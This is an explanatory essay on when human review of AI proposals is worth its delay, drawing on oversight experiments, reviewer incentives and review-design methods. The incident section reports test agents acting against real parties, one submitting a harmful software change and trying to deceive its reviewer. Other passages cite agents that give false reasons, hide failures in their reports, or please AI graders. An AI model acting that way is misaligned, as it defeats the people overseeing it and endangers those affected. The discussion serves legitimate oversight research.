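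When an AI suggests targets for planned air strikes, the pressure to hurry comes from the number of suggestions. In 2024, an Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account and said that its analysts had to examine targets independently. One officer can review 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but only two at half an hour each. An army that wants a long list of targets therefore has a reason to keep reviews short even if no enemy is about to fire.

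Gwern saw similar pressure in the American drone programme, where the Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its aircraft. He wrote that there were signs operational demands were slowly turning the pilots into rubber stamps. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose decisions people could audit only afterwards.

American policy permits such weapons. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles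 with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. Several governments have separately pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

Approval of this kind resembles the check that Knight Capital left out. It takes place before the weapon enters service, so officials can spend months on it without delaying any shot. But like any advance check, it depends on officials foreseeing the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Officials who had considered only massed missile attacks would have approved the Patriot rules that failed in 2003.

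Armed forces offer weaker evidence than trading or chess about how much human approval disadvantages the side that keeps it. Investigators can examine the wreckage and publish their findings when a battery fires too soon, but when a commander approves a strike too late, the target may have moved, and the public seldom learns how often that happens or whether it affected the war. The published record therefore contains more evidence of harm from haste than from waiting. Air defence is also unusual because the attacker sets the deadline. A group competing for money or influence can often choose which decisions to rush, and can avoid some contests that would leave its reviewers no time.

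## When does human review earn back the time it takes?

Human review can be worth the delay when it stops ruinous proposals. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how often the AI makes a bad mistake, how much damage each mistake does, and how many the manager catches.

### The break-even point

Suppose each cycle of investment adds 1% to a group's resources, but one cycle in a hundred ends in a disaster that halves them. Over 100 cycles, a delegating group would grow to 2.70 times its original size with no disasters, but to only 1.35 times with one, the typical number. A reviewing group whose manager stops every disaster reaches 1.35 times its original size in about 30 cycles, so it can keep pace with a typical delegating rival even if its cycles take 3.3 times as long.

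Logarithms turn this into a general rule. Growth of 1% per cycle corresponds to a rate of 0.995% (the natural logarithm of 1.01). A 1% chance of halving takes away 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.693%, which leaves about 0.30%. Let g be the growth rate without disasters, r the chance of a disaster in each cycle, and L the logarithm of the factor by which a disaster divides the group's resources. The delegating group typically grows by g − rL in each cycle of length T. If the manager catches a share q of the disasters and the review takes a time H, the reviewing group grows by g − (1 − q)rL in each cycle of length T + H. The two keep pace when H is

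T × qrL/(g − rL)

With nine hours of AI work per cycle and a manager who catches every disaster, H is almost 21 hours. The sixteen-hour overnight wait from the running example would then be worth it, even though it happens in every cycle. If the manager catches only half the disasters, H is about ten hours and the overnight wait takes more time than it saves.

The next table shows the longest review that pays for itself when the manager catches every disaster and each disaster halves the group's resources.

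| AI work per cycle | One disaster in 100 cycles | One disaster in 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 21 hours | 40 minutes |
| 54 minutes | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| 5.4 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 seconds |

Faster AI reduces the time worth spending on review. More reliable AI does too, because it makes fewer errors for reviewers to catch. AI is likely to improve in both ways, so a group that is right to insist on careful review today might find in a few years that the same review puts it behind its rivals.

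The size of the mistakes also matters. If each disaster destroys a tenth of the group's resources instead of half, and still happens once in 100 cycles, the nine-hour cycle justifies only about an hour of review. If disasters that halve resources happen more often than about once in 70 cycles, the typical delegating group shrinks, so a manager who catches them all is worth waiting for, however long the review takes. Checks that cause no delay, like the one Knight Capital skipped before its faulty program began trading, can be worthwhile even when disasters are very rare.

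### Why a lucky delegating group may still win

The break-even point compares the reviewing group with a typical rival, but when there are many rivals, the largest is unlikely to be typical. Suppose 1,000 delegating groups each go through 500 cycles, with a 1% chance per cycle of a disaster that halves the group. The reviewing group avoids every disaster, but its cycles take twice as long, so it completes 250 and grows 12-fold. The typical delegating group has five disasters and grows 4.5-fold.

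However, about seven of the 1,000 delegating groups have no disasters. They grow 145-fold and finish 12 times as large as the reviewing group. About a quarter of the delegating groups have three disasters or fewer, and these also finish larger than the reviewing group. A few very large winners raise the delegating groups' average growth to 11.8-fold, almost as much as the reviewing group's.

The reviewing group chose well if it wanted to do better than most of its rivals. But if the largest group can take control of something everybody needs, the reviewing group will probably lose to a lucky rival. Anyone who then studies the winner may conclude that review was a waste of time, although most groups with the winner's policy did badly.

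The winner's luck may not last, because it still has a 1% chance of disaster in every cycle. With typical luck from then on, the reviewing group would catch up after roughly another 1,270 of the winner's cycles. But the winner could start reviewing once it has something to lose, or use its lead to shut others out before a disaster happens.

All this assumes the disasters are independent. If the delegating groups run copies of the same AI, one flaw could hit them all in the same week, and having a thousand groups would no longer make it likely that one escapes.

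### Do people catch the mistakes?

Much of the evidence about people working with AI comes from experiments in which a person makes a decision with an AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 such studies, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the analysis in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%. Giving those people the final decision would have been slower and less accurate than letting the AI decide alone.

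According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either partner alone when the person was stronger. The overall shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer work has found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the older analysis. The studies vary widely, so neither figure predicts how a particular group would do. Combinations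 did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

Whether review is worth the time depends on catching disasters, so these averages don't settle the question. A manager who rejects several good factories and one ruinous one has a poor record of correct decisions but may have saved the company. In the example with a 1% chance of halving, a manager who stopped every disaster without causing any delay could reject nearly 70% of the good proposals and still keep pace with a typical rival.

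Two experiments from 2026 test more directly whether people notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it failed a set of automatic checks, and in a third it contained a mistake that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the undetected mistake in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

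Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so five more minutes of reading might not have helped everyone. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

If people caught disasters at the same rates, a nine-hour cycle would justify about twelve hours of review by an advanced programmer, but only three and a half by a beginner. For the participants as a whole, it would justify eight hours, half the overnight wait in the running example. Real disasters may be easier to spot than a small programming error, or much harder. Success rates on individual tasks in this experiment ranged from 8% to 75%.

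*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers either way, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones.

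With the new display, participants took 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer, down from 271. For a group in a race, catching the same share of mistakes sooner is an improvement. But participants also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. Some had approved an answer because the agent's method looked reasonable, without checking whether the agent had carried out each step properly. A manager could approve a bad factory in the same way, because the proposal followed a sensible plan.

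Human review adds more when people look at something the AI has not considered. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, noticed and fixed each mistake in laboratory work shared between people and several AI agents. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while people tended to notice results that made no scientific sense, particularly when they looked at graphs. People rarely fixed the mistakes themselves. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, but many of those involved several agents, so some of the benefit of a second opinion doesn't require a person.

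Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though they may simply have become more familiar with the tasks. A manager who buys factories will wait much longer for such feedback.

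*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Studies of how people oversee AI at work have only begun. The artificial tasks probably make reviewers look better than they would at work, because participants in both experiments saw mistakes constantly, while the manager of a reliable AI may go weeks without seeing one.

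### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

People who receive one request after another tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats this approval fatigue as part of a larger problem. Following an agent means keeping track of its plan, the tools it uses and what it has already done, often while it produces text faster than anyone can read. Under that load, people rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

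In the programming experiment, participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed the mistake in 1 of 11 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the agent fail may keep people careful for only a short time.

Competition can make this worse. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry, or after the AI had done well for a while. A group under pressure from a faster rival may therefore keep its approval step but benefit less from it.

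Reviewers' skills decline gradually as they delegate more work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when it needs their help, which she called an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is now happening with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who start their careers with agents may never learn to do the work they are supposed to check. If developers also train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals could train those models to produce bad work.

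Mitchell and colleagues draw these conclusions from other people's research, some of it early and some based on users' own accounts. They do not measure how fast reviewers of AI agents lose skill. They blame the decline on the way companies currently design agents, so they don't regard it as inevitable. But because reviewers' skill may decline, the share of mistakes a reviewing group's managers catch this year may be a poor guide to the share they will catch in five years.

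More reliable AI also makes people less attentive, a problem Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged résumés with an AI's help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

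### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

A reviewer who could stay alert still needs a reason to make the effort. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that motivating the reviewer costs more as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They consider an employer who can't see how hard a reviewer works and can only find out whether the final result is correct. The employer can pay more for good results but can't fine the reviewer for bad ones.

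Suppose a careful check takes £5 worth of effort and always finds any mistake. The employer offers the reviewer a bonus for every correct result. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £50 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The minimum rises to £500 if the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, and to £5,000 if it is wrong one time in a thousand. The employer would pay the £5,000 for nearly every proposal, since almost all of them are correct without a check.

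The check may still be well worth making. If a missed mistake costs the employer £10,000 and occurs once in a thousand proposals, each check saves £10 on average for £5 of effort. But an employer who has to offer £5,000 to get the check done will skip it.

In general, the necessary pay rises in proportion to 1/r, where r is the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues prove that this pay rises without limit as r approaches zero under any bonus scheme that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks, though the minimum they prove for all such schemes rises only with the logarithm of 1/r.

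Employers can give reviewers a reason to check carefully by planting mistakes. If an employer puts a deliberate error into one proposal in twenty and pays £100 to a reviewer who finds it, careful checking earns £5 per proposal on average, however reliable the AI is. Reviewers then spend a twentieth of their time on tests, and the planted errors have to look like real ones, because reviewers who learn to recognise them can collect the bonus and ignore everything else.

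According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms that can't motivate people to check the AI's work may put off using better AI, or prefer a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged. They may also switch from reviewing to delegating, letting the AI run unchecked and accepting occasional failures.

The argument is weaker for small groups. An owner who checks the company's own contracts bears the loss from a bad one, so they need no bonus to review carefully. The problem starts when owners have too many proposals to read themselves and have to hire reviewers, which is also when queues start to form.

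### When workers decide how carefully to check

Requiring someone to approve every proposal doesn't determine how carefully they read it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who finds a mistake does the task again. As the worker checks more, each additional bit of checking finds fewer mistakes and becomes more burdensome. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employing institution gives more weight to success and less to effort.

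In the worked example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. If the worker checks AI output too poorly for checking to be worthwhile, delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 points. This worker therefore delegates only when doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 points of effort.

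A slight increase in effort at that threshold therefore cuts the success rate abruptly from 75% to 65%. The institution loses 2.6 points through the extra failures and gains only about 0.4 from the worker's saved effort. Huang and colleagues show that such sudden switches don't depend on these particular numbers. A manager watching for a gradual decline in standards might see nothing wrong until workers had already stopped doing the work themselves.

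Improving the AI can make the results worse. If the task takes one point of effort, the same worker does it by hand when the AI is 65% reliable. At 70%, the worker delegates, because this saves the point of effort and loses only 0.7 points in expected success. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. But a worker who delegates to the original AI and catches 80% of its mistakes raises the success rate from 75% to 86%. Access to AI therefore widens the gap between good and bad checkers.

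The example's numbers are illustrative, and the basic model treats each task separately, leaving out rivals and queues. The main lesson for a reviewing group is that choosing good checkers may matter more than adding another approval.

### Taking over only after trouble

If an agent's mistakes come in clusters, a group can concentrate its checking on the periods when mistakes are most likely. For example, an agent that misunderstands one error message may edit the wrong file and then misread the results of that edit. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for such clusters in 163 sessions with coding agents and 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing objectives. In both sets, taking earlier mistakes into account improved their predictions of later ones. They describe this evidence as exploratory, partly because the labels for the coding mistakes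 are provisional.

They then simulated a project that could switch between two modes. In one, a person directed the work and chose how much to check. In the other, the AI worked alone at lower cost. Each mistake temporarily raised the chance of another, and checking weakened this effect. A program learned when to switch by maximising a score that combined the project's quality with its costs and risks.

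Simulations scored better when control switched between the AI and a person than when either stayed in charge throughout. Those that began with the AI in charge scored −93.6 with switching and −98.1 without it, and those that began with a person in charge scored −94.7 with switching and −96.0 without it.

The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In simulations that began with the AI in charge, a person had control for 0.9% of the time when each mistake had half its standard effect on later mistakes, 46.4% at the standard effect, and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%.

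In a race, each hour under human control sets a group back more when its rival is growing faster, so the second result suggests that a group could sensibly switch from mostly human to mostly AI control after a fairly modest change in the competition. The group would also have to know how strongly one mistake leads to another, which Yan and colleagues assumed in their simulations.

Unlike a real manager, the simulated supervisor also sees every relevant mistake as soon as it happens, and its checking doesn't get worse with fatigue. In the programming experiment, people missed most of the hidden mistakes, and a manager who hasn't noticed the first mistake has no reason to take over before the second. Switching works best for failures that are easy to see, such as a crashed program or a rejected payment.

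### A harmful contribution that a reviewer refused

Human review stopped one serious incident in July 2026. On the 28th, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, discovered that some agents had gone beyond their task during a security test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

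SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports that a student in Texas with no connection to the test had examined the change and warned the reviewer about it. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Review was worth the time in this case because a public software project can usually let a proposed change wait a few days, while a harmful change could reach everyone who uses the software. But one success doesn't show how often reviewers miss harmful changes, since the ones they miss may never be discovered.

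The person who refused the change worked on the software project and had no part in running the agent. At AISI, nobody was checking the agents' actions as they happened, and staff found the problem through a general security alarm. By October, the institute had introduced monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

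The incident also differs from the running example, in which the AI tries to do what its owners want. AISI (2026) later investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The mistakes in the programming and web-browsing experiments did not change in response to reviewers, but an agent trying to get a proposal approved can learn what makes a reviewer suspicious and try again. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its harmful proposals than of an aligned AI's mistakes.

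## Can review be made faster without becoming a formality?

A group can cut its review delay by spending less time on each proposal, sending fewer proposals to a person, or adding reviewers. The first two can also let more mistakes through, and a review that catches nothing wastes time. Many people already check selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what their AI agents may do, only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. The practitioners interviewed tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

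### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

Sorting proposals by stakes and reversibility reduces the number that need review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if wrong. Both matter because an action can be irreversible but low-stakes, like sending a birthday card, or reversible but expensive, like halting a production line for a day.

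Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals a day, at random times within an eight-hour working day, and five of them are irreversible and important. One manager needs 4.5 minutes to read each proposal, so reading all 100 takes 450 of the day's 480 minutes. By Bartolucci and Vivo's queue formula, a proposal then waits about 34 minutes before the manager gets to it. At five minutes each, the backlog would grow without limit. The table compares this with reviewing only the five, counting delays in working hours.

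| What the manager reviews | Reading time per proposal | Average delay per reviewed proposal | Total delay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.5 minutes | 38 minutes | 64 hours |
| The 5 irreversible ones | 4.5 minutes | Under 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| The 5 irreversible ones | 30 minutes | 37 minutes | 3 hours |

In the last row, the manager spends nearly seven times as long on each irreversible proposal as in the first row. Those proposals still wait no longer than they do in the first row, and the other 95 go ahead immediately.

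Suppose each hour of delay to a proposal costs the group £20, and one irreversible proposal in 100 would lose £1 million. The last row then saves about £1,200 a day compared with the first. If the manager stops every ruinous proposal that reaches her, letting one irreversible proposal through without review costs £10,000 on average, or eight days' savings. If that proposal is ruinous, the loss is more than three years' savings. Sending her a sixth proposal that didn't need review adds about 50 minutes of delay and costs £17. Anything doubtful should therefore go to her, as long as there isn't so much of it that she has to rush.

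The extra reading time may be worth more than the speed. Without review, the five irreversible proposals would lose the group £50,000 a day on average. If longer reading raised the share of ruinous proposals she catches by three percentage points, it would save £1,500 a day, more than the whole saving from shorter delays.

If the AI sorts its own proposals, one misunderstanding can produce both a bad proposal and the wrong label. For example, an AI that overlooks a clause forbidding resale may think the factory is a good purchase and that the group could easily resell it. Rules based on the type of action are less prone to this error. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit policy for each of several types, including money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. But categories that are too broad will stop many safe actions, and very narrow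 ones take a lot of work to maintain.

Sorting only postpones the capacity problem. If each review takes half an hour, the manager can review 16 proposals a day. If the number of irreversible proposals grows in proportion to the group, she reaches that limit after 1.7 doublings, or 20 months in an economy that doubles yearly.

### Rules and plans approved in advance

A standing rule also reduces the number of reviews. The manager might authorise the AI to buy any machine under £50,000 from an approved supplier, so these purchases don't have to wait for her. She can take a week over the rule without delaying the purchases it will later cover.

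Such a rule fails when conditions change, as the Patriot's rules did in 2003, or when a series of permitted actions adds up to something nobody would have approved. Fifty machines at £40,000 each cost £2 million, and the rule allows every one of them. A limit on total spending would help. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which the software coordinating several agents can call for a manual review when costs accumulate or the agents behave unusually, even if no single action breaks a rule.

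A person may also rely on a rule without knowing its contents. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits before delegating, such as forbidding an agent to use certain code libraries. This was harder for one developer, who worked with agents they had not set up.

Approving a plan is a more specific kind of advance approval. The manager reads the AI's plan for buying and equipping the factory, and one approval covers dozens of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving every action as a practice already showing strain, and lists plan review among the alternatives. Others include letting people modify a proposed action, having agents flag uncertainty, and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand control back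 so the person can change the details.

But a person who approves a plan can't catch errors that appear only when the AI carries it out, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. The manager may approve a payment to the seller, and the AI may then enter the wrong account number. A group could combine the two methods by approving the whole plan and then reviewing only the payment before it is sent.

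### Acting first and checking afterwards

If a group can reverse an action, it can let the AI act at once and review the result later. The review takes as long as before but no longer delays the action. In the running example, the AI could sign a contract on Monday evening that allows cancellation within seven days. The manager would still read it on Tuesday morning, and the group wouldn't lose the factory to a faster buyer. The seller would probably charge for the right to cancel, so that right is most worth paying for when another buyer is waiting.

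The right to undo a purchase can lose its value if the AI keeps taking actions that depend on it. Once the AI has signed, it may hire staff, order materials and promise deliveries. At six such actions an hour, there would be 96 to undo by nine the next morning, and some may involve people who refuse to cancel. The group can prevent this by letting the AI continue only with work that doesn't depend on the unreviewed decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can do something similar in the company's coding tool. It asks a question, continues with unrelated work and makes sensible assumptions if nobody replies, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

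Checking only a sample of completed actions reduces the number of reviews further. This works well for finding a repeated fault, but not for stopping a single disaster. Suppose the manager checks ten of the 95 reversible actions each day, chosen at random, and one action in 50 has the same flaw. She will see the first flawed action after five days on average, by which time about ten flawed actions have gone through. If she recognises only 39% of the flaws she sees, the rate at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment fixed hidden mistakes, finding the fault takes 13 days on average and about 24 flawed actions go through. That may be acceptable if the group can then correct them all. At the same recognition rate, she has about a 4% chance of catching a flaw that appears only once.

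### Where should reviewers look first?

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a rule for spreading limited oversight across different kinds of task. Let s be the share of tasks of one kind that the AI gets right without help, and let a be the amount of such work it does under supervision. Azevedo assumes that supervising this work costs

a²/√(s(1 − s))

The square means that doubling the amount of work of one kind quadruples the cost. The divisor comes from a statistical measure of how precisely results reveal a success rate, and makes supervision expensive where the AI is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The group wants the lowest total cost that still produces a required number of successes. At that point, a little more supervised work must cost the same per extra success for every kind of task. The extra cost is 2a/√(s(1 − s)) and the extra success is s, so a has to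 be proportional to

s√(s(1 − s))

A task receives the most supervised work when the AI gets it right 75% of the time. It receives 77% as much when the AI is right half the time, 64% as much when it is right 95% of the time, and 30% as much when it is right 99% of the time. Azevedo reasons that reviewers of a very weak AI mostly end up redoing its work, while reviewers of a very strong one seldom find anything wrong.

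The rule treats all failures as equally bad, which makes it a poor guide for the five irreversible proposals. An AI that is right about 99% of factory purchases would receive little supervision on them, even if the remaining 1% could ruin the group. It makes more sense to sort proposals by stakes first and then use a rule like this among those with similar stakes.

Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires. If reviewers check a share k of the work and catch a share c of the mistakes in it, the success rate rises from s to s + (1 − s)ck. If the AI is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of mistakes and the target is 80%, they have to check at least 85% of the work. Even if the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewers have to check 62% of the work to raise success to 97%. A group that checks only a small sample can therefore learn how well its AI is doing,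 but it improves the results very little.

If the group records only results after correction, it may not notice that its AI is getting worse. In one of Azevedo's examples, the AI is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes, so 90% of the finished work is correct. Someone who sees only the 90% may conclude that the AI no longer needs review. Azevedo calls this "masking" and recommends recording the AI's success rate before correction as well.

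Azevedo tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions and one partly reconstructed workflow. The simulated reviewers always catch the same share of mistakes and the simulated agents never adapt to the reviewers, so the tests leave out approval fatigue and attempts by agents to get around review.

### More reviewers

Adding even one reviewer can greatly reduce the delay. If a second manager takes half of the 100 proposals, the average delay falls from 38 minutes to six and a half. A third manager saves only one more minute, because nearly all of the remaining delay is reading time. In the running example, where the delay is mostly overnight, a colleague in another time zone would shorten it more than a second person in the same office.

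Adding reviewers won't speed up a chain of decisions in which each depends on the last, except by ensuring that someone is free when the next one arrives. Reviewers may also disagree, so that approval depends on who reads the proposal. When Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, the researchers' preferences between proposals answering the same question agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, about what chance would produce. After pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements, they agreed on 68% of the judgments in which they felt strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text.

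The discussions took an hour for every five questions, on top of an hour and a half of individual scoring. A group that adds reviewers to save time may therefore have to spend some of the time saved getting them to agree.

### AI that explains or criticises proposals

An AI assistant can shorten a review by summarising a proposal, pointing out its assumptions or arguing against it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that helped people catch wrong answers sooner, but not more often. An assistant can also check every proposal for problems that people would look for only occasionally.

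An agent's explanations don't help reviewers who don't read them, and several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. An explanation may also misdescribe what the agent did or why. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions that Google DeepMind researchers also anticipate attacks that use harmless-looking summaries written to get a hurried reviewer's approval.

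Good writing can mislead a reviewer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six AI models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals below the papers, but the gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. A manager who judges an AI's factory proposal by how well it reads could therefore overrate it.

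Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the few irreversible proposals, the manager could therefore write down her own view of the facts before reading the AI's recommendation. This slows the review, but sorting the proposals has freed up time for it.

### AI that predicts what a person would approve

A more radical method is to train an AI to predict the manager's decision and act on the prediction. If the prediction takes seconds, review delay almost disappears. But the group then depends on how well an AI can substitute for human judgment.

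In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where there is often no quick way to find out who was right. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from one to five. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs in which a highly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. An AI then had to identify the one the researcher preferred.

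The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents' abilities. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which model judges best.

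Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a related weakness in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If he is right, using a second AI to approve Astra's proposals could reward Astra for pleasing that AI.

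Some of the models' failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it spent little effort on each pair, so a quick, cheap stand-in may be a much worse judge than the same model given more time.

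The human benchmark also has problems. The 77% comes partly from combining scores by different people, and agreement was 83% where one other researcher had scored both proposals. These were also the clearest cases, chosen because someone strongly preferred one proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the AI had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The manager with 100 proposals a day has less than five minutes for each.

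These results are a strong reason not to let current models stand in for a researcher in deciding which safety research to fund. They are weaker evidence about routine purchases, where a group may have thousands of the same manager's past decisions for a model to learn from. The group could test the model by having it predict the manager's decisions for a few months while she still makes them all. Even a very accurate model would copy her mistakes, and it might fail when circumstances changed in ways her past decisions didn't cover.

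### When does it still count as human approval?

A system can enforce approval perfectly even if nobody exercises judgment. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a safeguard that stops robots from taking risky actions without approval. It blocked every unapproved high-risk request, and without it every such request went ahead. But the experiment generated the approvals at random, so this result didn't depend on anyone reviewing the requests carefully.

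Review is more than a formality only if the reviewer's decision depends on what is in the proposal. A manager who approves 99% of proposals may be careless, or her AI may be excellent. Planting some bad proposals among the real ones would help show which. If she approves 99% of the good proposals and 95% of the bad ones, her review contributes almost nothing, however long it takes. If she approves only 20% of the bad ones, it contributes a great deal, even if she decides in a minute.

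*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms' claims about their agents be testable by others. It defines five levels of autonomy. At one level, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. A firm's claim to operate at this level would fail if its records showed people accepting proposals by reflex. At the next level up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain, so the main risk shifts to the moment when a person has to take over. At the highest level, software enforces the limits and people learn of the decisions afterwards, as with a system that blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds.

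The person also needs a real alternative to saying yes. A manager may feel she has no choice if refusing a purchase means missing a deadline the AI has already agreed to. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, oversight includes being able to inspect the evidence, change or reject the plan, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state. The paper recommends measuring how often people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers, rather than just checking that there is an approval button.

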